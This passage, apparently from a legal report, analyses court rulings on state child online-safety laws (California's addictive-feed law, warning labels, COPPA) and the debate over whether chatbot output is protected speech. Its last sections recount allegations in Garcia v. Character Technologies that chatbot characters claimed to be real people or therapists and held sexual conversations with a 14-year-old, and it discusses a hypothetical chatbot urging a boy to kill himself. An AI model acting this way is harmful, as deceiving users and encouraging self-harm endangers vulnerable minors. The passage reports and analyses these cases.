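For now, the risk assessments, the data rules and the dark patterns rule are blocked. A provision that gave companies 90 days to correct violations is blocked along with the assessments, and the trial court must reconsider whether the legislature would have passed the rest of the law without it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the case, so the law may stay unenforced for some time. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "important shift" in the states' favor. Johnson filed a brief supporting California, and her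 reading is a little generous, because the age estimation rule survived on NetChoice's lack of evidence and the court never found the rule constitutional.

### California's law on addictive feeds

In 2024 California passed SB 976, a narrower law about how platforms choose posts. It defines an "addictive feed" as one that recommends or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. A platform needs a parent's verifiable consent to give a known minor such a feed. Without consent, it may still show her posts from accounts she follows, search results, or the next video in a series if it does not play automatically. Platforms must also let parents limit time on an addictive feed, and the default limit is one hour a day. The law covers only media that users generate or share, so it would not apply to a chatbot's own replies.

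NetChoice sued, and the trial judge, Edward Davila, blocked two parts of the law, one restricting notifications to minors and the other requiring companies to publish each year the number of minors using their services. California did not appeal those rulings. NetChoice appealed the decision on most of the other provisions, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit issued a mixed ruling on them.

The court blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default. Nelson reasoned that a platform could still show a post, and presumably say that others had reacted to it, but could not give the number. The rule therefore depended on what the platform said, and it failed strict scrutiny because California could have promoted voluntary tools for hiding the counts.

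The court let stand a different default setting, which made minors' accounts private so that only their connections could see their posts. Because the setting applied whatever the minor had to say, the court used intermediate scrutiny and found it a reasonable way to stop teenagers from seeking the approval of a worldwide audience. The choice of test depends on whether a rule targets a message, and the amount of speech it restricts matters only later. The two results therefore seem backwards to a teenager, because hiding her posts from the public limits her speech far more than hiding a number does.

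NetChoice's challenge to the feed rules failed for lack of evidence. The law might cover sites as different as ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com, and NetChoice had not explained how those sites choose what to show. It also could not sue on behalf of particular members without their taking part, because each company's algorithm works differently. NetChoice also argued that "addictive" is a vague insult, but the court answered that the statute's definition never relies on the word.

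### The mirror ruling

Meta, TikTok and Google then sued in their own names and described their systems in detail. Davila (2026) ruled against them on August 5, 2026, in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*.

Each company claimed that its feed conveys a message, in effect "we think you will find this interesting." Davila answered that the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests." He said a feed is made in two stages. The company first removes or demotes posts that break its community standards, and an algorithm then ranks the rest. Meta's system, for example, estimates the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combines the estimates into a score.

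Davila accepted that the first stage is expressive, because a company that bans hate speech is saying that hate speech is bad. SB 976 does not regulate that stage. He thought the second stage involves no such judgment. A platform can show someone cat videos because that person has watched them before, without its executives having made any judgment about cats. The companies replied that people designed the algorithms and chose their goals. Davila held that a decision to maximize engagement is not a message, because it leaves the algorithm to determine what is interesting.

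If ranking is not expression, the First Amendment does not apply to it, and California does not have to prove that the feeds harm children or that its rule is narrow. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state told the judge at a hearing in June about a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed. Under this reasoning, the judge did not have to decide how common such cases are.

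The companies also argued that the law violates their users' right to receive speech. Davila thought it did not, since minors can still search for any video. He distinguished *Playboy*, where daytime viewers had no such alternative.

The distinction between the two stages makes sense. The objection to the Texas and Florida laws was that they made platforms carry content they disliked, and a law against ranking by personal data does not do that. Davila also noted that a platform may, in its standards, condemn posts that encourage self-harm while its ranking system promotes them, and it is hard to see both as the company's opinion.

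Other parts of the order are easier to attack. In its *Moody* footnote, the Supreme Court declined to address feeds that follow users' behavior without regard to content standards, but these companies apply such standards. Facebook's feed was already personalized when Kagan used it as an example of expression. Davila replied that one expressive element does not make the whole feed expressive, but the Supreme Court has not said whether it would consider the elements separately.

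The ruling's treatment of users' rights is weaker still. Teenagers can't search YouTube's 20 billion videos for one they have never heard of. The Supreme Court wrote in *Playboy* that the difference between burdening speech and banning it is only a matter of degree. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, criticizes the feed ruling partly because it makes it harder for minors to find lawful material they enjoy. An appeals court that agreed with Calvert would have to choose a level of scrutiny. California would probably have a fair chance under the intermediate test, because the feed rules apply whatever a post's subject and parents can waive them.

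The order is preliminary, and Davila wrote that more facts could change the result. Later in August he refused to suspend enforcement during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would irreparably harm them (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported in September that the companies were pressing the Ninth Circuit to block the law. California filed its answer on October 6, calling the feeds "habit-forming, addictive" (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

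The same three companies have sued over a later California law, AB 1709, which bars platforms from using addictive feeds and other addictive features with minors. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* dismisses the new suits as mostly a repeat of the old one. EPIC, a privacy group, is not a neutral source, since it filed a brief that Davila cited in his order.

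### Arkansas's ban on harmful features

Arkansas's Act 901 of 2025 barred social media platforms from using a design, algorithm or feature that they knew, or should have known, would lead users to harms such as an eating disorder, a suicide attempt or addiction to the platform. That December, a federal judge blocked the law because it "prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech," as Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reported. This was a facial challenge, so such challenges are still possible after *Moody*.

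SB 976 and Act 901 both mention algorithms, but they require different things of a company. Under SB 976, engineers must stop using a minor's viewing history to rank posts, which they can do without reviewing any videos. Under Act 901, a company had to work out which features would cause which harms. A video about dieting might lead to an eating disorder, so the safest course would be to show fewer videos about dieting, including those from people in recovery. Companies can also obey a rule that names a practice more easily than one that names a bad result, but they can design around the named practice.

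Even a precisely worded design rule may fail if it covers the whole service. Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for users under 16, and a federal court in the state blocked it in 2026. California's one-hour default applies only to the personalized feed, so a teenager who reaches the limit can still read posts from accounts she follows.

### When the state can require a warning

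A required warning label makes a company deliver somebody else's message, though it does not stop the company from publishing anything. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, which the Supreme Court recognized in 1943 when it held that public schools may not force children to salute the flag. Yet governments require ingredient lists and safety warnings on many products. Two Supreme Court cases mark the boundary between the messages a government may require and those it may not.

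In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), Ohio disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court upheld the requirement that he disclose this. Under the lenient test it set, a state may make advertisers include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

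*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of *Zauderer*. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court held 5 to 4 that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is controversial. California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. That fact concerned the centers themselves, but the Court found the rule too burdensome. A center that wanted a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word statement, in as many as 13 languages in some counties. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

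States defend labels on social media as health warnings, while the companies say the harm is a matter of opinion. The companies won the first ruling, which concerned a Colorado law requiring platforms to tell minors about the effects of social media on their health. In November 2025, Judge William Martínez blocked the law because he found that it probably violated the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). Colorado appealed in December.

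Minnesota's law goes further because it applies to adults too. According to NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a covered platform must show a mental health warning every time anyone opens it. Users must acknowledge "the potential for harm" before continuing and can't permanently turn the warning off. The platform may add its own comments only if they do not obscure the state's message. Minnesota's health department published instructions for the warning in February 2026 and replaced them in June. NetChoice calls the two versions "vastly different." If so, the state will have some trouble presenting the text as settled fact.

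*No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that NetChoice sued over California's label in October. The label cites the U.S. Surgeon General's warning that social media is associated with harm to young people's mental health and has not been proven safe for them. This is the most careful wording of the four, because the Surgeon General did give that warning and it claims only an association, not a cause. Careful wording may not be enough, since the notice in *NIFLA* was also true. On November 13, NetChoice also sued New York, whose law requires labels on platforms with features such as addictive feeds. In the group's announcement, *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) called the labels "state-scripted."

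Stronger evidence of harm would make these labels less like Illinois's "18" sticker for video games, which Judge Williams treated as opinion. A warning about a specific feature would also be easier to defend than a general one, because it would be about the company's own product and easier to check.

### The law that has lasted

In October 1998 Congress passed two laws about children and the internet in the same spending bill. The Child Online Protection Act, which concerned sexual material, never took effect. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, known as COPPA, took effect in 2000 and is still in force.

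COPPA covers commercial websites and online services that are directed to children under 13 or that actually know a user is under 13. Before collecting a child's personal information, these services must tell a parent what they collect and get the parent's verifiable consent. Parents can see the information and have it deleted, and a service may not require a child to give more information than an activity needs. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle claims that they had tracked viewers of children's channels without parental consent.

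COPPA has survived partly because it does not restrict what a company may show a child. A website can publish stories, games or political arguments for ten-year-olds without anyone's permission, provided it collects no personal information from them. COPPA requires parental consent for collecting data, while Ohio's law requires it for using the service. Under COPPA, adults do not have to prove their age to read a page. The rules also list the information they cover, such as names, addresses and identifiers that follow a user from site to site, so a company's lawyer can apply them without deciding what is "materially detrimental" to a child.

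But a law that regulates data can still violate the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing. Vermont let others use the same records, so the law singled out one kind of speaker and one kind of message. Davila distinguished *Sorrell* because the drug companies in that case already had a message and used the data to deliver it better.

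COPPA also depends partly on content. To decide whether a site is directed to children, the Federal Trade Commission considers its subject matter, cartoons, music and celebrities. Ohio's list of factors is very similar. COPPA has probably avoided a serious challenge on this point partly because companies found it cheaper to comply, or to ban children under 13, than to litigate.

COPPA's narrow scope makes it easier to defend but leaves gaps. The law doesn't protect teenagers, and a general service with no actual knowledge of a child's age can treat the child as an adult. California's legislators wrote the Design Code with the second gap in mind.

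## The view that model output is protected speech

The laws described so far restricted words, pictures, games and posts that people had made. Their record in court is a much weaker guide to chatbot laws if a chatbot's replies are not speech. Judge Davila's ruling on California's rule on feeds meant that the state did not have to justify the rule under the First Amendment, and a state that won the same ruling about chatbot replies would not have to justify its rule either.

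Several law professors and free speech groups argue that model output is speech and that the First Amendment protects it. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) set out the basic case in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They do not think that a model has rights, since it has "no self to express." The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) takes the same position in *Same old playbook, new target*. A speaker on a FIRE podcast compared a model to a printing press, saying that freedom of the press means that Benjamin Franklin is free to operate the press, not that the machine is free.

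The speech rights therefore have to belong to people or companies. Supporters of protection point to the developers who build the model, the users who read its replies and the users who write the prompts.

### The developer as editor

A newspaper publisher hires reporters and sets rules for them, and the First Amendment protects the resulting paper even though the publisher did not write it. Volokh and colleagues think an AI company does something similar when it selects training text and uses human feedback to adjust the model's answers.

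Barthold (2026) makes the argument with fewer doubts in *AI + 1A*. He is a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes most regulation of online speech. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as expression. An AI company also chooses its training text, and the model tends to reproduce the range of opinions in that text. The company then trains the model further to refuse some requests and favor some kinds of answer.

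Barthold's best example is Google's Gemini. In early 2024 its image generator produced Black Nazis and multicultural Founding Fathers. People blamed Google, and Google changed the system. Barthold infers that the public saw the pictures as the result of Google's editorial choices. The episode shows that a developer controls the general character of what its model produces. It is weaker evidence that any single picture reflected an editorial choice, because nobody at Google had decided to draw a Black Nazi, and the company changed the system because it did not like the result.

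Clay Calvert, the critic of Davila's feed ruling, compares companion chatbots with video games in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The Supreme Court protected games in *Brown* because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue, and chatbots use both. Software has also long controlled how a game's characters react to the player. But in most games the software selects lines that a person wrote, whereas a chatbot generates its own.

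Volokh and colleagues see two problems with the argument from developers' choices. It may protect too much, since almost everything a company does affects what it says, and the First Amendment cannot cover every decision to hire or fire. It may also stretch the idea of a speaker, because nobody at the company may have written, seen or imagined a given reply. The law professor Dan Burk compares AI text to the sound in a seashell, which means something only to the person who hears it. Volokh and colleagues answer that people design models, unlike seashells, to produce meaningful text. But they conclude that the issue is hard, particularly for replies that no one could predict.

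Barthold thinks the unpredictability of a chatbot's output is irrelevant to whether it is protected speech. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court protected parade organizers who had let in almost everyone without editing the marchers' messages. Barthold argues that a chatbot company can likewise bring many voices together without approving each sentence. The comparison is imperfect because marchers in a parade know what they want to say.

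### The reader's right to receive

Volokh and colleagues call listeners' interests the "strongest argument" for protection. On this view, the First Amendment exists partly so that people can look for the truth and govern themselves, and they need access to information and ideas to do either. A court therefore does not have to decide whose speech a model's reply is.

The closest precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Under a federal law, the post office held communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee sent back a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it limited the addressee's First Amendment rights, without relying on any right of the sender, a foreign government. Volokh and colleagues add that a state could not ban Aristotle's works, even though courts have said that the dead have no constitutional rights.

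A state might answer that people have a right only to the speech that remains available after the state has regulated the companies producing it. Barthold replies by citing *Smith v. California* (1959), in which a Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted of possessing an obscene book. The ordinance held booksellers responsible for every book in the shop, whether or not they knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that a cautious bookseller would stock only books he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books as well. A chatbot company liable for every possible reply would have the same reason to make its model refuse anything doubtful.

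A harder objection is that every one of these precedents involved human authors, and the Court has sometimes said that the right to receive speech follows from someone else's right to send it. Barthold admits this but cites other passages that treat the listener's interest as independent. He also admits that *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protected a man's right to watch obscene films at home, depends partly on the privacy of the home. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig points to a 2011 decision that upheld a ban on election spending by certain foreigners, even though Americans would have heard their messages. Volokh and colleagues reply that special rules apply to foreigners in elections. They are probably right about that case, but *Lamont* still does not establish that readers have a right to text that no human wrote.

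Another practical difficulty is that the reader holds the right, but the company usually sues. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge let the company raise its users' rights, although she would not yet accept that its output was speech. In *NetChoice v. Yost*, two of the three judges refused to let an industry group argue on behalf of children whose interests conflicted with its members' profits. An AI companion company that earns more when teenagers stay longer can expect the same objection.

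### The user as author

People also use chatbots to produce speech of their own. Volokh and colleagues compare a model to a video camera. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a First Amendment right to film the police in public, even though the camera itself does not speak, because the person filming can then show the recording to others. The Supreme Court has also protected the materials newspapers use, striking down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink in 1983. Barthold cites that decision against a 2026 proposal in Minnesota to exclude artificial intelligence from the state constitution's guarantee of free speech.

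One objection to this view is that a camera records what its owner points it at, but a chatbot may produce something its user did not expect. Burning a flag in protest is expression, but accidentally dropping one into a fire is not, and users may have less control over models as models become more capable. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers this objection but concludes that people can still express themselves through an unpredictable tool.

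Treating the user as the speaker seems right for the prompt and for any text the user adopts, edits or publishes. It is less convincing for a reply the user has only read, since a person who asks a librarian a question is speaking but isn't the author of the answer.

### Homework, a smuggler and a boy who wants to die

Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot why the Roman Republic fell and gets a five-paragraph answer. Her right to read it is about as strong as her right to read an encyclopedia. The developer can take credit for the answer's accuracy and tone, but probably nobody at the company has a view of Julius Caesar that they wanted her to hear. The girl didn't write the answer either, and she asked because she didn't know it, although she would become an author if she worked the material into an essay.

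She then asks the chatbot to play a smuggler in a story they make up together. She now has a good claim to be a co-author, because each turn of the plot depends on what she types. The developer's claim is also stronger if its staff wrote the smuggler's name, history and temper, as a game studio would. On some services another user writes the character, and that user's speech is at stake too. The girl can also claim the right to read fiction. Volokh and colleagues mostly describe listeners as citizens in search of truth, which fits a question about Roman history better than a story about a smuggler, but *Brown* protected entertainment that few people would call educational.

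Finally, suppose a boy tells the chatbot that he wants to die. If the reply gives him the number of a crisis line, the company can fairly call that its own message, since it probably trained the model to respond that way. If the reply urges him to kill himself, the company will say it never wanted the model to produce that, so it can hardly also claim the reply as its editorial judgment. The boy didn't write the reply either. His own messages are speech, and FIRE objects to a New York bill that would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours after a user expressed possible thoughts of self-harm, but an objection to cutting him off does not protect the reply.

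Only the right to receive speech could protect that reply. That right would prevent a state from banning all discussion of suicide with minors, because the ban would include *Hamlet*, advice on prevention and questions from a worried friend. The boy seems to gain nothing from being urged to die, but American courts do not normally let the government ban speech because listeners would be better off without it, so a judge might still apply strict scrutiny. The state could win under that test, and Barthold says he is "completely open" to the idea that it could justify a rule against persuading a minor to commit suicide.

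Of the three arguments, the case for protection therefore depends mostly on listeners' rights. The law professor Evelyn Aswad describes the debate similarly in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026). She writes that supporters of protection rely at the very least on users' rights to receive information and create speech, and that developers' rights are a separate issue.

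Companies that rely on listeners' rights may have to accept some disclosure requirements. Volokh and colleagues suggest that these may be constitutional because extra information serves listeners. A rule that a chatbot must tell users it is a machine would fit that reasoning well. Barthold, who relies on the developer's rights as well as listeners', wants courts to apply strict scrutiny to such a rule. He doubts that many children think a chatbot is human.

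### The warning about political control

Supporters also warn that a government could control what models say if their output were unprotected. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state law restricting what AI programs may say about abortion, gender identity or climate change, or barring them from criticizing the government. Barthold adds that a president could order chatbots to agree that the 2020 election was stolen or to refuse to discuss Gaza. He compares a state-controlled model to the library in *Darkness at Noon*, Arthur Koestler's novel about Soviet totalitarianism, where officials replace old histories with new ones. A government could rewrite a model faster than a library, and readers might not notice.

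The fear has some basis. In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that requires models used by the federal government to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and names diversity programs as an ideology to avoid. Barthold thinks this order may be lawful because it concerns the government's own tools, but he asks readers to imagine it applied to every chatbot in the country. He also cites a 2025 poll in which 60 percent of American adults, and 74 percent of those under 30, said they used AI to find information.

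This is a strong argument against ruling that chatbot replies are not speech. It is weaker against a ruling that they are speech with less protection, because courts are suspicious of political bias even when the government regulates unprotected speech. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance against certain "fighting words," which governments may usually restrict, because the city had banned only those that expressed views it disliked. A court could similarly let a state restrict some chatbot replies to children but forbid it to choose the chatbot's politics. A company could not easily rely on *R.A.V.*, however, after a court had held that its model's words were not speech.

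### *Chiles v. Salazar* and chatbots that counsel

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Kaley Chiles, the Colorado counselor, partly because the state's law allowed her to offer acceptance and support to a gay client, or to help a client undergoing gender transition, but not to help clients who wanted to change their orientation or identity. The lower courts had treated the law as a rule about professional conduct and applied rational-basis review.

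Writing for eight justices, Justice Gorsuch rejected that approach. "The First Amendment is no word game," he wrote, and a state cannot turn talk into conduct by calling it treatment. He cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the government had described legal advice to terrorist groups as material support. The Court treated the advice as speech and reviewed the law strictly, although the government won.

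Gorsuch recognized two situations in which a law can restrict speech as a side effect of regulating conduct. The speech may be closely tied to something illegal, such as an offer to sell contraband. Or the law may apply whatever the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires is enforced against someone burning a flag. Colorado's law fit neither description. The state's lawyer had admitted that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give.

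Colorado also argued that states have always regulated bad medical care. Gorsuch answered that licensing laws traditionally concern a professional's qualifications, not her opinions, and that no state licensed counselors until 1976. He also distinguished malpractice suits, in which a patient has to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the law was meant mainly to regulate medical treatment and affected speech only incidentally.

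NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado* reads *Chiles* as a general rule that the government cannot avoid the First Amendment by renaming speech. That rule would make it harder for a state to defend limits on a chatbot's conversation by calling the conversation therapy or emotional manipulation. But nobody in *Chiles* doubted that a counselor's words were speech. Gorsuch based his reasoning on the right of "every individual" to decide how to speak, and a model is not an individual. A company would have to show that its chatbot's replies are speech before *Chiles* could help it.

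The decision may also be less useful against bans on AI therapy than some expected. Before the ruling, AEI suggested that the case could provide a "clear roadmap" for challenging such a ban in Illinois. But a rule that only qualified people may offer therapy does not favor one opinion over another, and Gorsuch accepted that licensing laws traditionally set qualifications. Chiles herself had a license. The case would be much more relevant to a New York bill that, according to Barthold, would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response" that amounted to unlicensed practice in fields such as law and medicine. That could stop a chatbot from explaining a statute or listing treatments for asthma.

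*Chiles* complicates rules about suicide. A law that lets a chatbot discourage suicide but not encourage it favors one viewpoint, as Colorado's law did. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court ruled in the case of a nurse who had urged people online to kill themselves. It held that the state could punish assisting a suicide but not merely encouraging or advising one. A state that wanted its law to survive a court challenge would probably target replies that provide a method or help with a plan.

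*How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) reports that litigants had begun to use *Chiles* in other disputes by July, although the majority had called the question before it narrow.

### The limits that supporters accept

Supporters of protection accept some legal limits on what chatbots may say. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, writes that AI output remains subject to the established exceptions, such as defamation. Barthold would let a state stop chatbots from falsely claiming to hold a professional license or telling users they don't need a doctor. He also accepts regulation of AI companies' data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, because these rules do not depend on the content of a model's output.

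Supporters concede more on sexual material. Barthold thinks a state may forbid sexually explicit conversations with minors. Andy Jung, also of TechFreedom, agrees in Techdirt's *Don’t Ban Kids From Using Chatbots* that such replies are "likely unprotected speech." He argues that completely banning minors from chatbots would fail because most of what they receive from them is lawful. As a less restrictive alternative, he proposes that lawmakers require parental controls or strict safeguards against sexual conversations.

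Fraud, threats and the sexual solicitation of a child are also unprotected, and a person who uses a chatbot to commit any of them has no First Amendment defense. The law is less clear when a chatbot produces the words without anyone intending it, because these exceptions usually depend on the speaker's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone for a threat unless he at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would find it threatening. A model has no state of mind that a court knows how to assess, and its developer may never have seen the message. If courts give chatbot replies the same protection as human speech and keep the exceptions unchanged, some replies that would be crimes if a person had written them may fall outside every exception.

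## The view that model output is not protected speech

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) argues that a model's replies should not be treated as protected speech, partly because the usual exceptions to free speech protection fit models poorly. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and an adviser to the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was concerned with chemical weapons and cyberattacks rather than children. He argued that if a chatbot's answers are somebody's protected speech, courts may block the laws most likely to prevent a disaster. A state that wants to regulate companion chatbots can use the same argument.

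### Whether anyone is communicating

Salib first argues that ChatGPT's answers are not its developer's speech. He compares a chatbot with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. The game's designer had something to say about such states. The software might generate some travelers at random, but if they kept praising the regime, the designer would rewrite it. OpenAI, by contrast, wants a program that can talk about anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, although probably nobody at OpenAI has ever wanted to comment on them. When Salib asked Anthropic's Claude for its favorite Beatle, it named Paul McCartney. Even if everyone at Anthropic prefers George Harrison, nobody there will consider that answer a fault.

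Volokh and colleagues think a company speaks through its model because it trains the model to give certain kinds of answers. Salib likens this training to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the daughter says "I love Aunt Jennifer," those are the daughter's words, and the mother may not like Aunt Jennifer at all.

The comparison works well for the examples about aunts and the Beatles. It works less well for a crisis-line message that the company trained the model to give, or for a companion app whose staff write the characters. Many of the new state laws cover companion apps.

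Salib's argument that the user is not the speaker is simpler. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine, Betty wrote the haiku, and it becomes Amber's speech only if she repeats it. Likewise, if a student asks a chatbot to draft part of a paper, the draft is not her speech until she accepts it. The U.S. Copyright Office used similar reasoning in 2023 when it considered whether users can claim copyright in AI-generated work. Salib makes an exception for a user who asks a model to repeat her own words.

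A model has no free speech rights of its own. In 2016 the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued that constitutional doctrine posed few obstacles to free speech rights for a sufficiently advanced AI, since it could contribute ideas as people do. Salib answers that Belgians in Belgium also contribute ideas but have no First Amendment rights. In 1983 a federal appeals court dismissed a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a cat said to talk, because he was not a person, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

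Corporations have speech rights, but Salib reads the Supreme Court's cases as giving them only the rights of the people behind them. On this reading, the company that owns a model has no speech right to assert if none of those people is speaking through it.

Some writers go further and deny that a model's text expresses anything. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models produce no speech because they have no intention to communicate. Meetali Jain, whose organization sued Character.AI, told the Columbia Journalism Review that words are different from speech and only speech deserves protection. Salib himself rejects a version of this argument by Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, who say that a model contributes no ideas because its output merely resembles its training data statistically. He points out that models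 solve problems that do not appear in that data. He is right to avoid the argument, since a reader can get an idea from a text even if whatever produced the text never had that idea.

Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, accepts that the Constitution protects humans but thinks humans are still present in model output. He would have courts ask how much of the training data people wrote, whether prompts shape the result and whether the system runs without human instruction. He concludes that the output of today's chatbots is still connected to humans. But the millions of people who wrote the training text did not send the chatbot's reply, and a judge would need to know a lot about a company's data to apply his test.

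### Knowing what one has said

Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, propose a rule meant to avoid arguments about what a developer wanted. Under this rule, a person's words are speech only if that person knows what the words are at the moment of speaking. A novelist meets this test because she knows what is in her novel, but nobody at OpenAI knows what ChatGPT is telling a particular child. Austin and Levy write that protecting such output would protect "speech that a speaker does not know he has said," which they say the Constitution has never done.

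Developers train modern models by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Austin and Levy would treat the output of every algorithm that relies on this method as unprotected. A programmer writes the rules of older software and can work out what it will do, but nobody writes a large model's rules or can read them well enough to predict its answers. Salib also stresses this difference.

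The parade in *Hurley* does not fully answer Austin and Levy, since each marcher knew what his own banner said. But their test has awkward results. Suppose two programs tell a child that Rome fell in 476, one because a programmer typed the sentence and the other because it learned the fact. The test would protect only the first, though the child reads the same thing. It would also deny protection to many feeds and search results, which is hard to reconcile with *Moody*, where the Supreme Court used Facebook's feed as an example of expression. Even Judge Davila's "mirror" ruling, which denied protection to personalized ranking, left the company's content standards protected.

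In *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, Dylan Moses (2026) thinks the idea of speech certainty is more complicated than it needs to be. He would deny protection at the moment of generation simply because the output is not human. The Supreme Court, he writes, has never protected nonhuman speech "absent some connection to a user or receiver." That qualification weakens his argument considerably, because a chatbot's reply nearly always has a receiver, the user who asked for it.

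### A Belgian Marxist and the right to listen

One reason to protect speech is that people need to express themselves to live as they choose. If neither the company nor the user is expressing anything through a chatbot's reply, and the model has no life to direct, protecting the reply doesn't serve that purpose. Salib adds that speech rights normally come with duties. The law can punish a person for fraud or threats, but it isn't clear how it could punish a model.

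This doesn't settle the question of readers' interests, on which supporters of protection mainly rely. Salib concedes that people can learn as much from a model as from a foreign scholar, so his treatment of readers is the most important part of his article. He accepts that readers have a First Amendment right but argues that it is weak when the speaker has no such right.

Salib relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak, under a law against admitting advocates of communism. Mandel had no right to enter, so the Supreme Court considered only the Americans' wish to hear him. It ruled for the government because officials had a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. Salib finds the same pattern in *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California stop journalists from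 choosing which prisoners to interview face to face.

The law professor Cass Sunstein thinks *Mandel* depended on the government's special power over immigration. In reply, Salib cites *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), where the Court protected a foreign union organizer from deportation for his publications. *Bridges* was also an immigration case, but the organizer lived in the United States and had speech rights of his own.

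This is a good answer to Sunstein, but it doesn't establish a general rule. Judges defer to officials at the border and in prisons on many subjects, and a homework chatbot involves neither setting. *Lamont*, the case about communist mail, also supports the opposite conclusion. Salib reads it as a privacy case, since the rule made dissidents identify themselves. Even on that reading, it would count against a law requiring every adult to show identification before asking a chatbot about politics.

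### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

A court first had to consider much of this after the death of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide the following February. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, and the defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit. A judge deciding such a request must assume that the complaint is true, so the 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, records Garcia's account and makes no findings about what caused her son's death.

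According to the complaint, Sewell talked mostly with characters imitating people from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged a few last messages with one of the characters. Its replies were affectionate and did not mention suicide, so a law that only banned chatbots from encouraging suicide might not have covered them. The complaint also objected to remarks that characters had made about suicide.

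Much of the complaint concerned how the company had built the app. The characters stammered, said "uhm" and appeared to pause to type. Many insisted that they were real people, and some claimed to be therapists. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children of 12.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users had a right to receive what the characters said. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes their motion to dismiss as the first in any of the chatbot suits.

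### What Judge Conway decided

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' rights. She relied on the 1976 case of an alcohol seller, which Judge Ritz later cited in *Yost*, and on a case in which a lecturer had asserted the rights of unmarried people to whom he had given contraceptives. Conway thought the company was in a similar position because Garcia wanted to restrict the app's distribution.

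Conway then considered whether the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind a chatbot, was speech that users could claim a right to receive. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." The defendants had compared Character.AI's characters with those in video games and its conversations with those on social media. She thought the question was how the app resembled those media, and that the defendants had not explained this.

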